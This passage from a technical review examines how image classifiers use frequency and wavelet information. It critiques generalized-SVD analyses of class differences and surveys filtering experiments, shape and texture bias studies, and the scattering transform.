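and takes the eigenvectors of $S$ as the columns of $V$. Let $w_k$ be the $k$-th column of $(V^{-1})^\top$. Multiplying an image's coefficients by $w_k$ and adding up the products gives the amount of pattern $k$ in that image, so $w_k$ acts as a filter for the pattern. The singular values follow from

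$$\sigma_{i,k}^2 = w_k^\top A_i\, w_k ,$$

which is the total energy that the filter picks up from the images of class $i$.

Both $V$ and the singular values therefore depend on the images only through the $A_i$. Dividing $A_i$ by the number of images in the class gives the class's second moments, which are the averages of products of pairs of coefficients. The only second moments in a class-average spectrum are the average squared sizes of the Fourier coefficients. The factorisation also uses products of different coefficients, so it retains some information about position and could detect, for instance, that one class tends to be bright at the top and dark at the bottom.

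The inverses in $S$ exist only if every class matrix has linearly independent columns, so Yousefzadeh and Huang have to select coefficients first. Kempf, Goulart and Duncan later removed this requirement by adding a multiple of $\sum_j A_j$ to each $A_i$ (*A Higher-Order Generalized Singular Value Decomposition for Rank Deficient Matrices*, 2021). The columns then need to be independent only when all the class matrices are stacked.

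### The patterns are not orthogonal

Yousefzadeh and Huang describe the shared patterns as orthogonal. Ponnapalli and colleagues prove something weaker: $V$ is real and invertible, and its columns have length one. Kempf and colleagues state outright that the shared matrix in the two-matrix version is not orthogonal. A small example confirms this. Suppose that images have only two coefficients and that

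$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The patterns are then $(1,-4)$ and $(3,2)$, before scaling to length one, and the lines along them meet at about 70 degrees. The first class has 6 times as much energy as the second in the pattern $(1,-4)$, and 4/3 times as much in $(3,2)$. With two classes, the patterns can be orthogonal only if $A_1$ and $A_2$ share a full set of eigenvectors, and there is no reason to expect this for image classes such as cats and dogs.

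The error affects how to read the paper's pictures of patterns. If the patterns were orthogonal, each would also be its own filter, but in the example the filter for $(1,-4)$ is proportional to $(2,-3)$, which is a different direction. A picture of a dog pattern shows what the pattern adds to an image, and may not look much like what its filter responds to.

The patterns are not orthogonal, which also affects the search for unusual images. Yousefzadeh and Huang measure the distance between two images by the distance between their rows of $U_i\Sigma_i$. This would equal the distance between the rescaled images in the selected coefficients if the patterns were orthogonal. Instead, it gives some directions more weight than others. The method still found sensible outliers, such as a dog with a red bucket on its head, which was among the most isolated dog images in CIFAR-10.

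### Results for cats, dogs and other classes

Yousefzadeh and Huang decomposed the cat and dog images of CIFAR-10 with Daubechies-2 wavelets, which produced 3,468 coefficients per image, and kept 3,000 of them. The total matches a single level of decomposition. The filter is four pixels long and, with padding at the borders, takes 17 positions along a side of 32 pixels, which gives $3 \times 4 \times 17^2 = 3{,}468$ coefficients for the three colour channels. A second level would have brought the total to 3,801. The experiment apparently separated only the finest scale from everything coarser, so it made little use of wavelets' ability to describe an image at many scales.

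For some patterns, the first 400 singular values differed clearly between cats and dogs. In a plot of how much the strongest cat pattern and the strongest dog pattern contributed to each image, the two classes overlapped heavily near the origin. The dog pattern contributed substantially to some dog images and to no cat images, but it contributed almost nothing to many dog images.

Classes that differ only in how much they vary should overlap this way. Suppose a coefficient follows a bell curve around zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 1 for cats and 2 for dogs. A large value is then more likely to come from a dog, but a small one is common in both classes. The best possible rule for guessing the class from this coefficient is right about 66% of the time. Classification from a single pattern can therefore be fairly poor even when the gap between singular values is large.

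When all ten classes were compared, trucks and automobiles had the largest singular values for many patterns. This separates them from the other classes but not from each other, and Yousefzadeh and Huang suggest comparing classes in groups or in pairs. The result may partly reflect contrast, because a class whose images vary more strongly overall has larger singular values for every pattern. Rescaling each image by the sum of its coefficients does not equalise this variation.

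With more than two classes, the factorisation also describes each class less completely. For two classes, the columns of $U_i$ are orthogonal, so the patterns and singular values together determine all the second moments of a class. Ponnapalli and colleagues show that the columns are not orthogonal in general for three or more classes. *Multi-context principal component analysis* (2026) presents a method that searches directly for patterns shared by only some of the groups, as trucks and automobiles seem to share, and can handle thousands of groups.

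For MNIST, Yousefzadeh and Huang kept 100 coefficients per image and compared the ten digits. Two patterns with a vertical stroke at the bottom had their largest singular values for 4, 7 and 9. A third pattern was strongest for 5 and 8, and a fourth was about equally strong for every digit. These associations look plausible, but the researchers interpreted selected patterns by eye, after seeing which digits the patterns belonged to.

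They also analysed 2,482 CT scans, 1,230 from patients with COVID-19 and 1,252 from patients without it. They kept 1,200 coefficients and reported a clear separation between the singular values of the two groups. They acknowledge that a radiologist would have to judge whether the patterns are medically useful.

### Random labels

Yousefzadeh and Huang then tested whether the differences between classes depend on correct labels. They assigned the CIFAR-10 images to the ten classes at random and repeated the factorisation. The singular values became nearly uniform across classes. Ships and trucks had differed noticeably in many patterns, but after the random assignment the difference fell to almost zero in nearly all of them.

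A network can fit randomly labelled images perfectly, so its training accuracy does not show that the labels are meaningless. In this case, the factorisation can detect meaningless labels without a test set. The result is good evidence that the real classes of CIFAR-10 differ in their second moments by more than they would by chance.

The test is much less sensitive to partial label noise. Randomising 20% of the labels did not change the results much. Each class's second moments then become 80% of their original value plus 20% of the average over all classes, so the differences between classes shrink by only a fifth. If a pattern has energy 4 in one class, 1 in another and 2 on average, the energies become 3.6 and 1.2, and the ratio between the two singular values falls from 2 to about 1.7. Someone examining an unfamiliar dataset could not tell whether labelling errors had caused this smaller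 difference or the classes were more alike.

### How large a difference can chance produce?

The published random-label test covers only the ten-class comparison, so it does not show that the differences between cats and dogs, or between the two groups of CT scans, exceed chance. Chance is harder to rule out with two classes, because the factorisation finds the directions in which the two sets of images differ most. With thousands of directions available, it will find large differences even between random halves of one population. With ten random groups, no direction can maximise the difference between every pair, so accidental differences between any two groups tend to average out.

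Random-matrix theory shows how large the accidental differences can be. Suppose that two groups of $n$ images come from the same population, that their $m$ coefficients follow bell curves, and that $q = m/n$ is below 1. For large $n$ and $m$, the ratio between the two groups' singular values for the same pattern will range from about $1/r$ to $r$, where

$$r = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2q - q^2}}{1-q}.$$

The value of $r$ depends only on $q$, however the coefficients are correlated:

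| Comparison | Images per group | Coefficients | Largest ratio expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 5,000 | 3,000 | about 4.8 |
| CT scans | about 1,240 | 1,200 | about 60 |

These figures are only a rough guide, because photographs do not follow bell curves exactly, but they show that a clear separation between singular values may mean nothing. The problem is worst for the CT scans, where each group has barely more images than coefficients. If a group had fewer images than coefficients, all its images would measure exactly zero in some direction. With 1,230 images and 1,200 coefficients, the images will measure almost zero in some directions, whatever they show.

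This problem hardly arises in the gene data that Ponnapalli and colleagues designed the method for. Each of their matrices had 17 columns, and the smallest had 3,167 rows, so the corresponding ratio is about 1.1. Shuffling the labels on the cat and dog images many times and repeating the factorisation each time would show how much of the reported difference is real.

### Wavelets compared with pixels

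The factorisation gives the same result on wavelet coefficients as on pixels, provided that one keeps all the coefficients of an orthonormal transform and does not rescale the images. In fact, any invertible linear transform leads to the same patterns. Let $T$ be the matrix of the transform. Each $A_i$ becomes $T A_i T^\top$, so each product $A_i A_j^{-1}$ becomes

$$T A_i T^\top \left(T A_j T^\top\right)^{-1} = T A_i A_j^{-1} T^{-1}.$$

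The eigenvectors change from $v_k$ to $Tv_k$, and transforming them back to pixels recovers the original patterns. Rescaling a pattern to length one multiplies its singular values by the same factor in every class, so their ratios between classes stay the same.

The wavelet transform probably had little effect on the comparison of cats and dogs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at least 396 of its 3,468 wavelet coefficients are combinations of the others. Yousefzadeh and Huang kept 3,000 independent coefficients, which retain all but 72 of the 3,072 dimensions. The factorisation therefore had the same information as the pixels would have provided, except for those 72 dimensions and the rescaling of each image.

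To support their use of wavelets, Yousefzadeh and Huang also applied the factorisation directly to the pixels of the CT scans. They used the same procedure to select 1,200 of the 8,190 pixels, but some were at the edges of the image and had nothing to do with the disease. The resulting patterns looked vague and scattered. The 1,200 wavelet coefficients had covered most of the image and produced clearer patterns.

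The difference comes from the selection, because 1,200 coarse wavelet coefficients, which each summarise a whole region, preserve far more of an image than 1,200 pixels, which each describe one point. In a 32 by 32 photograph that follows the power law, the lowest quarter or so of the frequencies holds 78% of the energy, whereas a random quarter of the pixels holds about a quarter of it. Wavelets have a real advantage here, but it is the same one that makes them useful for image compression. A comparison with scans shrunk to about 35 by 35 pixels would have been fairer, because each pixel would also have summarised a region.

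The pixel experiment also confirms that the patterns are not orthogonal. When Yousefzadeh and Huang rebuilt a scan by adding one pattern at a time, the error rose sharply in the early stages. If the patterns were orthogonal, each one would remove its own part of the error, and the total could never rise. They attribute the rise to patterns that add noise to the image.

### From patterns to predictions

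Yousefzadeh and Huang train no classifier on their patterns, and their convex-hull rule for MNIST does not use the patterns either. They say that deep neural networks can recognise images reconstructed from a limited number of patterns, but they do not test this. On one CT scan, about 400 patterns reproduced most of the distinctive features, and 1,000 reproduced the scan almost perfectly. This shows how well the patterns compress that scan, but a network might still misclassify the reconstruction, because a small pixel error can remove a detail that the classification depends on.

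A later study comes closer to testing whether such a factorisation can identify classes. Sobrinho, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison*, compared pairs of MNIST digits using raw pixels and no wavelets. They took 900 training images of each digit and asked how economically each set could reproduce a new image $z$ as a weighted sum. If $x$ and $y$ are the smallest sets of weights that reproduce $z$ from the first and second digit's images, their score is the angle

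$$\theta(z) = \arctan\frac{\|x\|}{\|y\|}.$$

An angle near 0 degrees means that the first digit's images reproduce $z$ more efficiently, and an angle near 90 degrees means that the second digit's images do. At 45 degrees, both do equally well.

For the pairs 1 and 5, 3 and 9, and 0 and 7, the two digits' angles on the test images clustered towards opposite ends of the range. The angles for 4 and 9, which look more alike, fell closer to 45 degrees and overlapped more. The factorisation did not use the test images, so accidental differences between the training sets cannot explain the separation. Sobrinho and colleagues present the score as a way to inspect data, not as a competitive classifier, and have not yet measured its sensitivity to noise or preprocessing. But their result shows that second moments alone, computed from pixels, can distinguish some pairs of handwritten digits.

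### What second moments miss

Two classes can have identical second moments and still be perfectly separable. Suppose that each coefficient in the first class is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In the second class, each coefficient is 0 half the time, and otherwise $+\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$ with equal probability. All the coefficients are independent. In both classes, every coefficient has a mean of zero, and the mean of its square is 1, because

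$$\tfrac12(1)^2 + \tfrac12(-1)^2 = 1, \qquad \tfrac12(0)^2 + \tfrac14(\sqrt2)^2 + \tfrac14(-\sqrt2)^2 = 1.$$

The average product of any two different coefficients is zero in both classes. The factorisation therefore finds no difference between the classes beyond sampling error, as if the labels were random, and Sobrinho and colleagues' score would be about 45 degrees for every image. Yet the absolute value of a single coefficient identifies the class, because it is always 1 in the first class and never 1 in the second.

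The classes differ in their fourth moments. The average fourth power of a coefficient is 1 in the first class and 2 in the second, where the same energy is concentrated in fewer coefficients. Images can differ in this way too. Faint texture over a whole picture and a few sharp edges on a plain background can contribute the same average energy to every wavelet coefficient, if the edges appear in different places from image to image. A network can detect the difference with a simple nonlinear operation such as taking absolute values. So if the class differences in a factorisation disappear, the labels may be random, or the classes may differ in something other than their second moments.

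## Which frequencies do trained classifiers use?

Ordinary image classifiers use fine detail that people hardly notice, but a network of the same design can often do nearly as well without it. The evidence comes mainly from filtering the images and then retraining or retesting a network.

### Training and testing on filtered images

Jo and Bengio asked why networks with excellent test accuracy are so easy to fool with adversarial perturbations. They suspected that the networks had learned superficial statistics shared by the training and test images. To test this, they changed the Fourier statistics of CIFAR-10 and SVHN while keeping the objects recognisable. They made one version of each dataset with the low-pass filters described earlier (radius 11 for CIFAR-10). For another, they drew a random mask that deleted each Fourier coefficient with probability 0.1, separately in each colour channel,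 and applied the same mask to every image.

They trained one network on each version and tested it on all the versions. They also trained a network on the unfiltered, low-pass and randomly filtered images together. These were the errors of their 200-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest error in a row:

| Training images | Error on unfiltered images | Error on low-pass images | Error on randomly filtered images | Gap (points) |
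|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% | 18.2 |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% | 10.7 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% | 28.3 |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% | 1.9 |

Depth made little difference. With 92 layers instead of 200, the gaps were 20.2, 11.5, 28.3 and 2.0 points. The gaps on SVHN followed much the same pattern but were smaller, at most 7.9 points. Jo and Bengio conclude that deep convolutional networks tend to learn surface regularities of a dataset instead of abstract concepts.

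The low-pass column is the most informative because it shows that the network trained on ordinary images relied on high frequencies more than necessary. The network trained on low-pass images had an error of 7.1% on them, so the frequencies beyond radius 11 add about two points of accuracy for a network of this design. The network trained on ordinary images lost 18 points when those frequencies were removed.

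Part of that loss may occur because the filtered images look unfamiliar. But the network trained on low-pass images had not been trained on high frequencies either, and its error fell slightly when they were present. Adding unfamiliar fine detail evidently does less harm than removing familiar detail. Under the power law, the low-pass filter removes about 15% of the variation in a CIFAR-10 image, and a random mask removes about 10% on average. The ordinary network's error rose by 18 points with the low-pass filter and by 6 with the random one, so the increase isn't proportional to the amount of variation removed. This comparison is weak, though, because Jo and Bengio used a single random mask and a single training seed.

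The network trained on all three versions came within half a point of the best network on each. The dependence on particular frequencies therefore came from the training data, and these architectures could avoid it. Jo and Bengio doubt that the combined training taught the network anything more abstract. They compare it to adversarial training, which adds adversarially perturbed images to the training set but does not protect a network against every other kind of perturbation. Testing the combined network with a filter not used in training would have helped to settle the question.

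The gap can also be misleading as a summary. On SVHN, the 200-layer network trained on all versions had a lower error on every version than the one trained on low-pass images. Its gap was larger, at 2.9 points compared with 1.3, only because it did so well on unfiltered images.

### Classifying from high frequencies alone

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 test images into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12 and gave both parts to a trained ResNet-18. They present eight images for which the network correctly classified the original and the high-frequency part, which a person can barely make out, but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. They selected these images and do not report how many test images behave this way. The examples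 show that a network can classify some images from high frequencies alone, but not that it usually does.

They tried the same kind of split on an object detector, a network that locates and names the objects in a photograph. Its average precision, a standard score for detectors, was 35.6% on the original photographs, 27.5% on the low-frequency parts and 10.7% on the high-frequency parts. Some loss on the low-frequency parts is unsurprising, since blurring makes small objects hard for people to see too. But in 1,684 of the 5,000 photographs the detector recognised some objects better after blurring, and the researchers could not see why. Almost any change to the inputs will raise some scores by chance, so this count needs to be compared with the count for another mild distortion.

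Wang and colleagues also trained new ResNet-18 networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of CIFAR-10, and tested them on unfiltered images:

| Cutoff radius | Accuracy after training on low frequencies | Accuracy after training on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the high-frequency networks did hardly better than chance except at the lowest cutoff. Yet each of them fitted at least 93% of its own training images. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link between low frequencies and labels generalises much better than the link between high frequencies and labels.

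Yin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained ImageNet classifiers on severely filtered images and tested them on images filtered the same way. Accuracy was above 30% when a low-pass filter had reduced the images to blobs of colour, and about 50% when a high-pass filter had left only detail so faint that the researchers had to amplify it to see it. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

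The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Yin and colleagues measured how much information about the labels the high frequencies contain. Wang and colleagues measured whether a network trained on high frequencies could still classify images once the low frequencies were restored. Since most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies, the test images consisted largely of components that were missing from the training images. They also rescaled the filtered training images to the usual range of pixel values, so the fine detail was probably fainter in the test images than in training.

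A network trained on low frequencies has an easier test than one trained on high frequencies, because the high frequencies it has not seen are weak. Comparing the information in the two bands on CIFAR-10 would require testing each network on images filtered like its training images, and the table does not include those results. The datasets also differ, since a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image can hold finer detail than a CIFAR-10 image.

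Even the low-frequency results depend heavily on the training procedure. With a cutoff of 12, Wang and colleagues' network was about 10 points less accurate than their ordinary network, which reached 85.6%. Jo and Bengio's network had a slightly stricter cutoff of 11 and lost only about one point on the same unfiltered test images. At a cutoff of 16, the filter removes only the weak coefficients in the corners of the spectrum, but Wang and colleagues' network still lost more than 8 points. The rescaling, or some other part of their training procedure, probably caused much of this loss.

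Yin and colleagues also trained networks with milder filters permanently attached to the input. On ImageNet, a low-pass filter that kept 2,025 of the 50,176 coefficients in each channel, about 4%, reduced accuracy only from 76.2% to 70.8%. On CIFAR-10, keeping 225 of 1,024 coefficients reduced accuracy from 96.3% to 92.4%.

Their mild high-pass filters reduced accuracy even less, to 75.0% and 93.8%, but these filters removed very little. They kept a square of coefficients around the highest frequency, only one coefficient narrower than the whole spectrum. Such a filter deletes the mean brightness and the waves that run exactly across or down the image, but it keeps a coarse diagonal wave with one cycle in each direction. Accuracy after this kind of high-pass filtering is therefore weak evidence about whether a network needs low frequencies.

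### Sufficient, necessary or merely used

A band of frequencies can be sufficient for a task, necessary for it, or used by a particular network, and establishing each requires a different experiment. The table shows what one can conclude from each combination of training and test images.

| Training images | Test images | If accuracy is high | If accuracy is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the band | Only the band | The band is sufficient for the task | This design did not learn the task from the band |
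| Everything except the band | Everything except the band | The band is not necessary for the task | The band is necessary, at least for this design |
| Unfiltered | Only the band | The band is sufficient for this network | The network needs other frequencies, or the images are too unfamiliar |
| Unfiltered | Everything except the band | This network does not need the band | The network uses the band, or the images are too unfamiliar |
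| Only the band | Unfiltered | What the network learned transfers to ordinary images | The added frequencies disrupt it, or it learned nothing general |

Images often contain the same information about a label at several scales, so a frequency band can be sufficient for classification without being necessary. Yin and colleagues found that, after severe filtering, either coarse colours or faint detail was enough to classify ImageNet images far better than chance. When two bands are each enough to identify a class, ordinary training may lead a network to use either or both, and retraining on filtered images cannot show which. In Jo and Bengio's experiments, a retrained network could classify CIFAR-10 almost as well without the frequencies beyond radius 11, but the ordinary network did much worse on low-pass images, which suggests that it uses those frequencies.

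A frequency band can also be only partly sufficient or necessary for classification. An accuracy of 50% on filtered ImageNet images that look almost blank is impressive, but it is about 26 points below the accuracy on unfiltered images.

### Learned Fourier masks

A researcher who picks a cutoff radius in advance can only compare discs and rings of frequencies. Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, had an optimisation procedure find the important frequencies instead. They trained VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on 4,710 greyscale images from five ImageNet classes, and then fixed its parameters. In front of the network they placed a mask $M$, which multiplies each Fourier coefficient of the image by an adjustable number. Let $\bar{x}$ be the masked version of an image $x$ with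 label $y$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network's loss, which measures how far its output is from the correct label. The procedure finds the mask that minimises

$$\sum_{x} e^{\left[\mathcal{L}(\bar{x},\,y) - \mathcal{L}(x,\,y)\right]^2} + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1 .$$

The first term grows if the mask changes the loss in either direction. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the mask's entries, which pushes as many of them as possible towards zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

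Applying a single frequency mask to all 1,934 validation images left the network's accuracy unchanged. The mask's shape depended on how the network was trained. Training on randomly rescaled images shifted the mask towards low frequencies, while training on rotated images shifted it towards high ones. Training on images moved horizontally or vertically had a mixed effect.

Karantzas and colleagues then computed a separate mask for each image that the network classified correctly. These masks kept very few frequencies. The masked images looked like patches of texture and people could not recognise them, but the network still classified them correctly. When the researchers kept only the removed frequencies instead, people could recognise the objects, but the network's accuracy fell by about 45%. A linear classifier could also predict an image's class from its mask. The researchers conclude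 that a small set of class-specific frequencies determines the network's decision.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The procedure uses the image's label and the network's loss to choose the mask, so it can find any combination of frequencies that produces the right output, much as an attacker finds a perturbation that produces a wrong one. The mask can therefore carry information about the label. Karantzas and colleagues report that masks computed from the original images restored the network's accuracy on adversarially perturbed copies. These masks may isolate the frequencies that matter, or they may only steer the network towards the correct class. Applying the mask from one image to other images of the same class and of different classes would help to distinguish these explanations.

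Even so, the per-image masks show that a few frequencies can be enough for this network, and the 45% drop shows that the network is sensitive to losing them. The objection applies less to the single mask for the whole validation set, since that mask can't encode each image's label.

### The frequency channels of people and networks

Critical-band masking, a method from hearing and vision research, masks a band of frequencies with noise instead of removing it. If the noise makes a task much harder, the band lies within the observer's "channel" for that task. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used this method to compare 14 people with 76 networks.

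Both groups sorted ImageNet pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, clock and truck. The researchers converted the pictures to greyscale, reduced their contrast to 20%, and added noise confined to one octave at a time. The seven octaves were centred at frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles across the image. For each octave, the researchers estimated the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the resulting sensitivities. The channel's bandwidth is the width of this curve at half its height.

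Using octaves makes the comparison fair because the noise had the same total power in each octave, and a typical photograph also has about the same energy in each. The ratio of noise to picture was therefore roughly constant across octaves, so differences in sensitivity mostly reflect the observer.

The human channel was 1.0 octave wide, which agrees with earlier measurements for letters and striped patterns. The network channels ranged from 2.3 octaves, for the vision transformer ViT-B, to 6.0 octaves, for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. Noise too coarse or too fine to impair human recognition can therefore still disrupt a network.

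Estimates for the widest channels are the least certain, because a channel 6 octaves wide covers nearly the whole tested range and the fit uses seven points measured at only four noise strengths. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because they practised on 50 noisy pictures with feedback and the networks did not.

Critical-band masking measures a network's sensitivity to noise at different frequencies, so a wide channel may include frequencies from which the network gets no useful information. Photographs contain little energy in any single high-frequency coefficient, so ordinary training may never teach a network to ignore strong noise there. Subramanian and colleagues point out that masking with noise and filtering the image give different results even in people. Showing that a network relies on the content of a band also requires a filtering test.

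### Texture and shape

The frequency experiments relate to a debate about whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. An observer's shape bias is the share of these pictures it classifies by shape. Subramanian and colleagues use a figure of 99% for people, while most of their networks scored between 10% and 20%. Networks with narrower frequency channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Channel bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks, and adding the channel's centre and peak sensitivity raised this to 51%. These are correlations among existing networks, and the researchers say further experiments are needed to establish whether the relationship is causal.

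High frequencies in an image come from sharp outlines as well as fine texture, and some texture, such as broad stripes on an animal, contributes to the low frequencies. A network that loses accuracy under a low-pass filter may therefore rely on outlines as much as on surface detail.

Training strongly influences these preferences. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reported that convolutional networks can learn to classify ambiguous images by shape at least as easily as by texture. Training on images with colour distortion, noise and blur substantially reduced texture bias, while training on random crops increased it.

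*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the mixed pictures exaggerate the difference between networks and people. The texture usually fills the background as well as the object, which gives it more weight in a network that pools evidence from the whole picture. The supposed textures also contain pieces of outline. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

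They tested reliance on each feature by suppressing it. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A grid of 3 by 3 disrupts the overall shape, and a grid of 6 by 6 also breaks up local parts. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. To remove colour, they turned the picture grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures in 16 categories. This table shows how much of its original accuracy each kept:

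| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Swin (transformer) | 92% | 71% | 91% | 94% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The finer shuffle hurt the basic ResNet-50's performance most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shape. The pieces were about 75 pixels wide in the coarser grid and 37 in the finer one, so the network apparently needs structures that fit inside the larger pieces but not the smaller ones. But the finer grid also adds more artificial borders, which could reduce performance even if every useful part were intact.

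The evidence against texture bias is less decisive than the paper's title suggests. Burgert and colleagues found that their texture filter left about half of the high-frequency energy in ImageNet pictures, so the network could still have been using much of the fine detail. The network also lost a fifth of its accuracy under this partial suppression, compared with 2% for people. The researchers acknowledge that none of their transformations removes a feature completely. The pictures may also have been unusually easy for networks, because the researchers mostly chose ones that a trained ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence.

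The effect of training is clearer. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture, but the one trained with the modern procedure, which uses stronger augmentation and a longer schedule, retained more than twice as much accuracy after the finer shuffle. Some of those augmentations resemble the shuffle and may have prepared the network for it. The ViT retained about as much accuracy as the modern ResNet-50, so replacing convolution with a transformer need not change much by itself.

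The features a classifier uses also depend on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on five sets of aerial and satellite images, and reducing texture substantially lowered performance on all five. Fields and residential areas are easier to identify by their surface patterns than by their outlines. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

### Newer transformers and vision-language models

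CLIP came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' tests. It learns by matching pictures to their captions, and they suggest that this favours the meaning of a picture over its low-level details. Another comparison also indicates that models trained with captions retain less fine detail. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the researchers removed all frequencies below 32 cycles across the image. They passed the remaining detail through fixed, pretrained models and trained a linear classifier on the outputs, using 16 images per class. These were the average accuracies over 11 datasets:

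| Model | Type of training | Accuracy on high frequencies | Share of accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images only | 56.1% | 65% |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 49.5% | 60% |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 44.7% | 54% |
| CLIP | Images and text | 36.7% | 49% |

This test combines retraining and probing. The linear classifier learns from filtered images, but the model that supplies its inputs was trained on ordinary ones. A low score may mean that the model discards fine detail, or that it handles unfamiliar images badly. The models also differ in their training data, so the captions may not be the only cause. Still, even CLIP kept about half of its accuracy, so its outputs contain a good deal of information from high frequencies.

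Fine detail can also influence models trained with captions. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that blurring or shrinking the test images increased shape bias in almost every model tested. The effect was particularly strong in OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP, especially those that divide the image into patches of 14 pixels instead of 32. The paper suggests that smaller patches may encourage a model to use fine texture. The models' errors usually became more like people's under mild filtering and less like them under stronger filtering.

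In an ordinary photograph, shape and texture indicate the same object, so a model that uses both can do without one. This can explain why CLIP's performance fell only slightly when Burgert and colleagues reduced texture. When shape and texture indicate different objects, texture can change the answer. Blurring reduces its influence, and the models can then classify more of these pictures by shape without any retraining, so they had evidently already learned to recognise the shapes.

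Some recent studies apply Fourier analysis inside vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models represent each image patch by a list of numbers called a token, and the tokens form a grid. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) describes an experiment that removed only the highest band of frequencies across this grid, the most rapid changes from one token to the next, at several depths in the model. Performance fell most on tasks that involve reading text or charts, and less on general questions about pictures.

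How quickly tokens change across the grid does not directly show which input frequencies matter, because a single token can describe detail much finer than its patch. For example, tokens for a patch of grass and a patch of gravel could fully record each patch's texture, even if the tokens change only slowly across the grid.

*Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) applies a similar analysis to attention, the weights that determine how much each word of a question draws on each image token. It maps these weights over the picture and measures how much of the map's variation is coarse and how much is fine. The idea is that a question about whether a cat is present should produce a coarser map than one about the colour of a particular cup. The map has one value per patch, so the finest pattern it can contain repeats every two patches. With patches of 14 pixels, that is every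 28 pixels, or 8 cycles across a picture 224 pixels wide. The measure can indicate which parts of the picture a model attends to, but not whether it uses the fine texture there.

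## Do wavelet features account for what networks learn?

Fixed wavelet features are enough for a classifier to recognise handwritten digits and textures. On photographs, classifiers built on these features perform far worse than learned networks, unless training also determines how to combine the features. Other methods start from an ordinary trained network and estimate which wavelet coefficients of a given image it responds to.

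### The scattering transform

The scattering transform of Bruna and Mallat turns an image into a list of features without any training. It has four steps:

1. Filter the image with wavelets at several scales and in several directions, which gives one map of coefficients for each combination.
2. Replace every coefficient with its absolute value.
3. Average each map over a window, for example 8 pixels wide, and keep the averages as features.
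4. Go back to the maps from step 2, filter them with coarser wavelets, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

The wavelets come in pairs, with the second a quarter of a cycle behind the first. Their outputs, $a$ and $b$, are the real and imaginary parts of one complex coefficient. Suppose a pattern of stripes gives the values 1 and 0. If the stripes move by an eighth of a cycle, the values become about 0.71 and 0.71, and after a quarter of a cycle they are 0 and 1. The absolute value of the coefficient, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, is 1 in all three positions.

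Averaging discards the positions of strong responses within the window, and the second round recovers some of this information. For a brick wall, the first round measures how much vertical edge there is, and the second can detect that the edges recur at regular intervals. Writing $\star$ for filtering, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ for the two wavelets and $\phi$ for the averaging window, a second-round feature is

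$$S(x) = \bigl|\,|x \star \psi_1| \star \psi_2\,\bigr| \star \phi .$$

*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) used three scales and eight directions for CIFAR-10. This gives each colour channel 1 map of plain averages, 24 first-round maps and 192 second-round maps. Each map has 4 by 4 positions, so an image of 3,072 numbers becomes a list of 10,416.

The second round has little energy but matters for classification. Using windows of 8 pixels on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, Bruna and Mallat found 76% of the energy in the plain averages, 22% in the first round and 1.5% in the second. Yet adding the second round reduced their error on MNIST from 0.62% to 0.43%. A third round improved results only marginally, so they stopped at two.

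### Why the absolute value matters

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. If $T$ is a linear wavelet transform and $W$ holds the weights, then $W(Tx) = (WT)x$, so every linear classifier on wavelet coefficients is also a linear classifier on pixels. As Zarka and colleagues point out, no linear transform can improve the best result of a linear classifier.

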